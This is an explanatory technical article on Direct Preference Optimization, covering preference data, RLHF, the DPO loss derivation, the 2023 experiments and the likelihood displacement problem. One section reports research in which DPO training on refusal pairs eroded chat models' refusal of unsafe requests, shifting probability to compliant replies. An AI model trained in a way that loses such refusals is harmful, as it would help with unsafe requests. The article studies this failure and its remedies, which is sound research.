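# Direct Preference Optimization for single replies and multi-turn conversations

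## Preference data, reward models and the objective DPO starts from

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgments, made by people or other models, about which of two replies is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. RLHF first trains a separate model to score replies, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that score highly. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with an ordinary classification loss.

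According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), DPO had produced no clearly influential models until late 2023, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 appeared after their developers found a lower learning rate. It then became a standard finishing step for openly released models. The original paper deals with single replies, where each example consists of a prompt, two answers and a preference between them. Chatbots and software agents work over many turns, and extending DPO to a whole conversation creates problems in both the mathematics and the data collection. Many of these problems come from the objective that DPO inherits from RLHF.

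### How a language model assigns a probability to a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of an entire reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the reply tokens before it.

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

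Here y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the reply, and π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In this case the policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over replies.

A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. A reply of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 4 in 10^20. Numbers that small are awkward to work with, so people normally use the log-probability, log π(y | x), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. For the 200-token reply, this is about −45. Each further token adds a negative number or zero, so a long reply usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

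Training on web text teaches a model to continue text, not necessarily to answer questions. Lambert notes that such a model, asked for the capital of France, might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer by imitating good replies. People, or nowadays often stronger models, write these replies to a large set of prompts, and training raises their log-probability token by token. The loss, −log π(y | x), is the same one used on web text, except that trainers mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss so that the model is trained only to produce the reply. In a conversation they also mask the user's messages, and train on either all of the model's replies or only the last one.

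Training a model to imitate good replies requires someone to write them, and it gives the model no examples to avoid. Comparisons help with both problems because someone only has to pick the better of two replies, and the rejected one is an example to avoid.

### What a comparison records

Picking the better of two replies is usually much easier than writing an ideal one, which takes skill and time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but may be unable to demonstrate it. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like one. The team taught the robot to do backflips with about an hour of such feedback. On their standard test tasks, contractors took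 only three to five seconds for the average comparison. The team also found that, in some domains, people could compare clips more easily than give each one an absolute score.

Comparisons are still noisy. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people comparing two summaries from the same model agreed about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% when a human had written one summary and a weaker model the other. Absolute scores may well be noisier. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), researchers collected both scores and direct comparisons of images, then converted the scores into comparisons on the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.306 for the converted scores and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. The gap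 is modest, and a result for images may not carry over to text.

To learn from choices like these, one needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each reply has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

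P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The letters w and l stand for the winner and the loser. Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other. If two judges choose independently and both follow the model, they agree about 65% of the time, as on the hard summary comparisons, when the reward gap is about 1.2, and close to 80% of the time when it is about 2.

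Preference data depend only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves every prediction the same. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, so we can't use comparisons between replies to the same prompt to tell whether a model handles tax questions better than poems. DPO depends on two results that Rafailov and colleagues prove. Reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict identical preferences, and they lead to the same best policy under the RLHF objective described below.

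The Bradley-Terry model simplifies human preferences by putting every reply to a prompt on a single scale, as if all judges wanted the same thing. It also implies that judges almost never err when the gap between two replies is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Lambert warns that a winning reply may still be wrong, because the label only means that the judge preferred it to the alternative shown.

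### The three stages of RLHF

The pipeline that later work used as a template comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Their team at OpenAI turned GPT-3, a raw text predictor, into InstructGPT.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on labellers' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model, written π_ref.

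Then they fitted a reward model. Labellers ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The reward model's loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores both replies equally, 0.31 when it scores the preferred reply 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores the preferred reply 1 point lower.

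The last stage is reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The policy starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model, and training searches for the version of it that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

E denotes an average over prompts from the dataset and replies that the policy generates, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Averaging the log-ratio, log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), over many replies sampled from the policy estimates this divergence. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy shifts towards replies that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes the divergence.

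Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that picks A 90% of the time has an average reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference model. A policy that always picks A has a reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.69. The objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence, so the 90% policy scores higher when β = 0.5 (0.72 against 0.65) but lower when β = 0.1 (0.86 against 0.93).

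The objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, trained on replies that resemble those of the fine-tuned model. Its scores may be badly wrong for very different replies, and without the penalty the policy would learn to produce replies that it scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

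This objective is awkward to maximise because a reply is a string of discrete choices, so trainers cannot differentiate the reward through the text back to the weights. They use reinforcement learning instead, which for RLHF has usually meant Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts the penalty, β times the log-ratio. Another network, the value model, estimates the reward still to come at each token. The advantage is the reward that followed minus this estimate. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO also limits the size of the change by removing a token from the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. After one to four updates, the policy generates a new batch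 of replies.

Labellers preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

However, PPO needs four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. All four are typically large language models, and the policy and value model need extra memory for gradients because they are updated during training. The policy must also generate new replies token by token throughout the run. Rafailov and colleagues object to this combination of training several models and sampling inside the training loop. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model, and it learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

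Reinforcement learning has since become lighter. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value model and compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. It still has to generate replies during training, often more per prompt than PPO. The extra computation may be worthwhile. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, thinks reinforcement learning keeps winning out over simpler methods, though he admits that its advantage is hard to quantify.

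### From a single reply to a conversation

In standard RLHF, each episode ends after one reply, and the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the model wrote. In a conversation, the model's reply affects the next message it receives, so describing this setting requires some more terms.

For example, an online shop might use a language model to answer its customers. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The model asks for the order number, and she gives it. The model queries the shop's order database, which returns a record showing that the kettle arrived nine days ago and that the shop gives refunds for thirty days. The model confirms the refund.

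A turn is one reply by the model and the answer it receives from a user or a tool. The kettle conversation has three turns, so T = 3. The request for the order number is a_1 and the customer's answer is o_1. The database query is a_2 and the record is o_2. The confirmation is a_3, which ends the conversation. The history s_t is everything before the reply a_t, so s_1 is the complaint, s_2 adds the first turn, and s_3 adds the second. The trajectory τ is the whole conversation, from complaint to confirmation. A single reply is the special case T = 1, with s_1 as the prompt x and a_1 as the reply y.

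The probability of a trajectory is a product over turns, much as the probability of a reply is a product over tokens, except that the model supplies only some of the factors:

P(τ) = P(s_1) × π(a_1 | s_1) × P(o_1 | s_1, a_1) × π(a_2 | s_2) × P(o_2 | s_2, a_2) × π(a_3 | s_3)

Training can make the model more likely to issue the database query, but it does not affect how the customer answers a given question or what the database contains.

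In another attempt at the same complaint, the model again asks for the order number and the customer gives it, but the model tells her that the refund period has expired without checking the database. She protests, the model apologises, and she leaves without her money. Anyone would rank the conversation that ended in a refund higher. But both conversations open with the same sensible question, and a single preference label for the pair doesn't show at which turn the worse one went wrong.

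Well before DPO, Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between video clips of behaviour, taking the reward of a clip to be the sum of the rewards of its steps. The clips generally began in different states because the researchers did not assume they could reset the system to a chosen state. They acknowledge that this makes a person's choice harder to interpret, because one clip can look better simply because the robot was already upright when it began.

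On-policy data consists of samples from the model being trained. For the shop's current model, that includes the conversations it held this morning but not last year's chats between customers and human staff. In PPO, the term strictly means samples from the current weights or from weights a few updates old. Lambert uses it more loosely for preference data, to mean replies from the current family of models. He considers such data the best kind for preference training but concedes that the need for it is not well documented. A fixed file of comparisons can be on-policy only at the start of training, because each update moves the policy further from the model that wrote the replies, and basic DPO never collects new ones.

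## How DPO turns a preference pair into a policy loss

PPO improves the policy by trial and error, but the RLHF objective has an exact solution. If the policy can be any probability distribution, a short formula, older than DPO, gives the best policy for a known reward. Every policy is also the best one for some reward, and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to write that reward in terms of the policy. This let them fit the policy directly to people's comparisons.

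### The best policy for a known reward

To get the best policy, take the reference model's probability of each reply, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescale so that the probabilities add to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sum Z(x), called the partition function, runs over every possible reply to the prompt.

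The proof is short. Taking logarithms in the first line and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

If we put this expression for r into the RLHF objective for one prompt and write the KL divergence as an average log-ratio, the reference model drops out:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*, where it equals β log Z(x).

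Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, with β = 1:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 | 0.380 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.161 | −0.620 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 | −0.620 |

The fourth column adds up to Z(x) = 1.859, and dividing each entry by this total gives the optimal probabilities. A becomes more likely, while B and C become less likely but stay in a ratio of three to two because their rewards are equal. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.731 and a KL divergence of 0.111, so it scores 0.620, which is log 1.859. The unchanged reference model would score 0.5, and a policy that always chose A would score 0.307. With β = 0.5 the penalty is weaker, and the optimal probability of A rises to 0.881.

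With only three possible replies, Z(x) is easy to compute by hand. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^940 possible replies of 200 tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them. One could estimate Z(x) from a sample of replies, but Rafailov and colleagues consider even that too much computation for the formula to be of much direct use. DPO does not need to compute or estimate Z(x).

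### Why the partition function cancels

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a person's choice from the difference between two rewards. Writing each reward in terms of the optimal policy and subtracting gives

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. In the table, A's log-ratio minus B's is 0.380 + 0.620 = 1, which is the difference between their rewards. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would therefore prefer A to B 73% of the time. We can calculate this from the two language models' probabilities without knowing either reward or computing Z(x).

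This works only because both replies answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels. Suppose a second prompt, x′, has three possible replies, all with a reward of 3. Because the rewards are equal, the best policy for x′ is the reference model itself, so every log-ratio is 0 and log Z(x′) = 3. Reply A, which answers the first prompt, has a reward of 1. Its log-ratio is 0.380 higher than that of any reply to x′, but its reward is 2 lower. The discrepancy of 2.380 is the difference between log Z(x′) and log Z(x), which no longer cancels.

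The term β log Z(x) is the highest score the objective can reach on a prompt, so it varies with how good the available replies are. Any method that trains on unpaired replies has to deal with it. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use data in which each prompt has one reply and a score, such as a thumbs-up from a user. They have no second reply whose reward they could subtract to cancel β log Z(x), so they train a value function alongside the policy to estimate it. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024), which compares replies across prompts, describes the need for a shared prompt as a limit on where DPO applies.

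In a conversation, the history takes the place of the prompt. Two replies that follow different histories therefore have different partition functions, even if both conversations began with the same message.

The term β log Z(x) also affects PPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the best policy, but that without a baseline like this the gradient can vary widely between samples. PPO's value model can supply the baseline, though it may be hard to train. DPO needs no baseline because it uses only the difference in reward between two replies.

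### The loss

So far π* has been the unknown best policy for people's true rewards. DPO puts the policy under training, π_θ, in its place and adjusts θ until the resulting probabilities match the choices people made. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

and training minimises its average over all pairs. This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. That quantity is the implicit reward. The implicit reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one is the margin, so the loss is simply −log σ(margin).

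The DPO loss is computed from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to replies already in the dataset. Because those replies are fixed, trainers can differentiate the loss with respect to the policy's weights without reinforcement learning.

The same method extends to rankings of more than two replies. Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks each reply as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. Z(x) cancels at every step because all the replies answer the same prompt. With two replies, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

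### The reward model inside the policy

Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The policy's weights, which generate replies, can also be used to score them against a reference model. A reply's score is β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and its log-probability under the reference model.

In the three-reply example, the original rewards were 1, 0 and 0, but the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 0.380, −0.620 and −0.620. Each is lower by log Z(x) = 0.620. Because this shift is the same for every reply, it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, as these two do, into one equivalence class.

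Theorem 1 of the DPO paper is that every class contains a reward function of the form β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for some policy π. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. The result stays in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. The result also equals β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference model, by the earlier formula. The theorem requires a positive β and a reference model that gives every reply some probability.

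Each class contains only one such function. If two differed by f(x), one policy's probabilities would all be exp(f(x)/β) times the other's. Each policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so f(x) must be 0.

In theory, therefore, using log-ratios as rewards does not limit which preferences DPO can fit. For any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could fit, some policy could fit it too, and that policy would already be optimal for the reward.

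The theorem assumes that any policy can be chosen. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that a real network has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompt and reply, so it can express only some distributions. They show that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true reward among the rewards the network can express, and that which fit is closest depends on how often each pair of replies appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward, DPO still finds the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise the two methods can produce different policies, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the judges. How much this matters for a network with billions of weights has to be tested empirically.

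### What one update does

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β × σ(−margin) × (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))

The expression in the last brackets is the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Gradient descent moves the policy's parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on σ(−margin). This factor is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a person would have made the opposite choice. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin.

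An appendix to the original paper reverses the sign of the margin in the weight, which would give the largest updates to pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly. The main text and the step-by-step derivation in Lambert's *Lecture 6* give the correct sign.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the preferred reply has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected reply −3. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred reply, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. For a 200-token reply, a log-ratio of +2 means each token's probability is only about 1% higher on average.

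The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0, every pair has a loss of 0.693, and every weight is 0.5. The policy has since improved on this pair, so the pair's weight has fallen to about three quarters of its starting value. If the policy had moved the wrong way, with log-ratios of −3 and +2, the loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.622.

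When judges disagree about a pair, their labels push the margin between the two implicit rewards in opposite directions. If 73 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B, these effects cancel at a margin of 1, where the implicit rewards reproduce the split because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Most datasets have just one label per pair, so only what the model learns from other pairs can counter that label's effect on the margin.

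The margin measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not which reply the policy is more likely to write. Suppose the reference model gave the preferred reply in the worked pair a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. The changes of +2 and −3 bring these to −58 and −53, so the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected reply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from cases like this that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred reply the higher probability. But the substitution behind the loss doesn't need this condition, because the formula for π* holds for any reference model that gives every reply some probability. Yang and colleagues also note that the RLHF optimum can itself favour the rejected reply if the reference model favours it strongly enough, and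 DPO inherits the same objective.

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even though β also multiplies the gradient. To express a reward gap of 1, the two log-ratios need to differ by 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1 and 2 when β = 0.5. With the larger β, the weight therefore shrinks after a smaller change in the probabilities. Lambert adds that the dataset and β together fix how far DPO's solution lies from the reference model, whereas reinforcement learning applies its penalty to fresh samples throughout training, and some runs adjust the penalty's strength along the way.

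Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred replies and lowers that of rejected ones, without a weight that shrinks as the policy improves. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the method can keep lowering a rejected reply's log-probability indefinitely. On Reddit posts, the resulting model produced summaries consisting mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless.

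### The training procedure

The whole method fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
given: triples (x, y_w, y_l), a frozen reference model π_ref, and β
start the policy π_θ as a copy of π_ref

for each batch of triples:
    for each triple in the batch:
        policy_w = log π_θ(y_w | x)
        policy_l = log π_θ(y_l | x)
        ref_w    = log π_ref(y_w | x)      # no gradient
        ref_l    = log π_ref(y_l | x)      # no gradient
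        margin   = β × ((policy_w − ref_w) − (policy_l − ref_l))
        loss     = −log σ(margin)
    adjust θ to reduce the average loss over the batch
```

Each triple needs four log-probabilities, two from each model. The reference model never changes, so one can compute its two log-probabilities for every triple before training, store them with the data, and remove the model from memory.

Most implementations turn each pair into two complete sequences, the prompt with the preferred reply and the prompt with the rejected one, and process both in the same batch. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) points out that this needlessly processes the prompt twice. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal results for the prompt are the same whichever reply follows. The waste is small for a one-line question but grows with the length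 of the shared prompt.

Ideally, the reference model is the fine-tuned model that wrote the replies in the dataset. That model is often unavailable because people reuse public preference data. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned another model on the preferred replies alone, so that the reference model would at least give reasonable probability to the kind of text in the data. By default they set β to 0.1 (0.5 for summarisation), used batches of 64 pairs, and raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps.

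### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, including one designed so that they would know the true reward. In that task, they gave GPT-2-large the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review, which it had to finish with positive sentiment. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs from each set, for a total of 150,000 comparisons.

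A method can always get more reward by drifting further from the reference model, so they plotted average reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs, varying how strictly each method constrained the policy. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly instead of a learned reward model. Errors in a reward model can't explain that result, which suggests that the problem was PPO's search, at least as they ran it. The task was easy, though, with openings of only a few words, a small model, and a classifier whose scores were always consistent, unlike human judgments.

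For the second task, models summarised Reddit posts. The team started from a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that others had fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and trained it on human preferences from earlier research. GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with both models at temperature 0, where they always chose the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as the original GPT-J's, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the starting model.

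They also tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen during preference training. With summaries sampled at temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's to the ones supplied with the articles 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts.

The four-percentage-point gap is meaningful only if GPT-4 is a reliable judge, so the team compared its judgments with people's. They recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare summaries from several models with those from PPO at temperature 0. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, in 58% of 272 judgments. GPT-4 was as good a judge as another person by the standard of agreement, since it agreed with an individual volunteer 67% of the time and two volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time.

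But GPT-4's verdict depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred DPO's to PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked for concision, the figure rose to 54%. They used the second wording for their main results because it matched the volunteers' choices more closely and because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but DPO's lead is narrow if one extra instruction can reverse it. The human result also comes from only about 150 pairs of summaries, most of them judged twice.

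The third task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each ends with two replies and a label for the preferred one. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred replies to create a reference model, and then applied DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the new model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies. It performed as well as or better than sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which is too slow for everyday use.

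This experiment lacked a proper comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a public PPO model trained on the same dataset but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They instead treated the best of 128 replies as a rough stand-in for what PPO could achieve.

The tests also used only dialogues with one message from the person and one reply from the assistant. A model could do well on them without asking a useful question, remembering an earlier answer or recovering from a mistake.

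Some sample replies show that GPT-4 could be a poor judge. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred reply was 11, and GPT-4 chose it and called it accurate.

None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They also reported that they had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. Later comparisons are less favourable to DPO. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of this literature, one team found that carefully tuned PPO beats DPO, and another found that PPO improved on DPO by 2.5%, while better preference data brought an improvement of 8%. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored models on eight kinds of task. On SmolLM-3B, DPO averaged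 4.70 and PPO 4.94, compared with 4.84 before any preference training. On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO averaged 6.45 and PPO 6.23, compared with 6.33 before preference training.

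## Where the DPO loss goes wrong on single replies

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so both can fall while the loss improves. In the worked pair, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin and loss, but the policy would be 37% as likely as the reference model to write the preferred reply, instead of 7.4 times as likely. Other replies would have gained the probability that these two lost, and the loss has no term for those replies.

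### Why the preferred reply can become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall "likelihood displacement". *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a clear case, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Between the first and thousandth passes through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred replies fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected replies from −259 to −437. A thousand passes is far more than usual, but the averages had already dropped to −281 and −335 by the hundredth.

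This seems odd, because each update pushes the preferred reply up and the rejected one down. The trouble is that both replies share the same weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small step in the direction g_w − g_l changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The product g_w · g_l measures how far a change that raises one reply's probability also raises the other's. If it exceeds ‖g_w‖², the update lowers the probability of the preferred reply as well as the rejected one. For example, with ‖g_w‖² = 1, g_w · g_l = 2 and ‖g_l‖² = 8, the change is −1 for the preferred reply and −6 for the rejected one. The margin still grows, because the difference between the two changes is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

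Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token replies. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

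They explain this by how a model scores the next token, which is to multiply each token's vector by the hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding towards the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Much of what the two words have in common cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and any token whose vector points that way gains probability, even one with the opposite meaning.

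For longer replies, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every token of each reply, which gives H_w and H_l, and compute a similarity score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score is the formula for the change in the preferred reply's likelihood, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the likelihood will fall. They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by training on 512-pair groups with different scores. Preferred replies lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. *Smaug* (2024) had linked the fall to pairs whose replies differ by only a few edits, but edit distance did not predict it in these tests.

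### When displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues' main experiment concerned safety. They sampled two replies per prompt from each of two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. If both had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals.

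DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as in the "No" over "Never" case. Both refusals became less probable, and some of the probability they lost went to replies that complied.

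Lowering the probability of a chosen reply can be correct. In the earlier three-reply example, the best policy made B less likely because A was better, and that would be right even if a judge had picked B over C. But a pair containing only B and C gives no evidence about A, so the data doesn't ensure that the probability lost by the pair goes to better replies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a common pattern in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already highly likely under the model.

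Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, since DPO has worked well there. *AIPO* (2024) supports this with a variant of DPO whose performance improved while the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected replies fell. Displacement seems most dangerous when replies fall into sharply different kinds, such as refusing and complying, and when most pairs compare two replies of the same kind.

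### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy is to reward the policy directly for making the preferred reply likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

L = −log σ(margin) − α × log π_θ(y_w | x) / |y_w|

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred reply and α sets the weight of the new term, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over tokens.

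They used Llama-2-70B-chat to generate 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The starting model solved 55.6% of the test problems. One round of plain DPO raised this to 61.8%, and one round with the extra term, on the same pairs, raised it to 73.1%. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell with plain DPO and rose with the extra term. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached only 65.2% and also made the incorrect ones more likely, so both parts of the loss were needed to reach 73.1%.

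Pang and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.1. For a 200-token reply, the likelihood term then pushes up the preferred log-probability with a constant strength of 1/200 = 0.005. The DPO term pushes with a strength of β × σ(−margin), which is 0.05 at the start of training and falls as the margin grows. Once the margin passes about 2.9, the DPO term is the weaker of the two.

In the refusal experiment, the likelihood term also stopped the drop, but Razin and colleagues got more refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, and keeping more brought the problem back. The method therefore discards at least 85% of the dataset, which is expensive if people labelled it.

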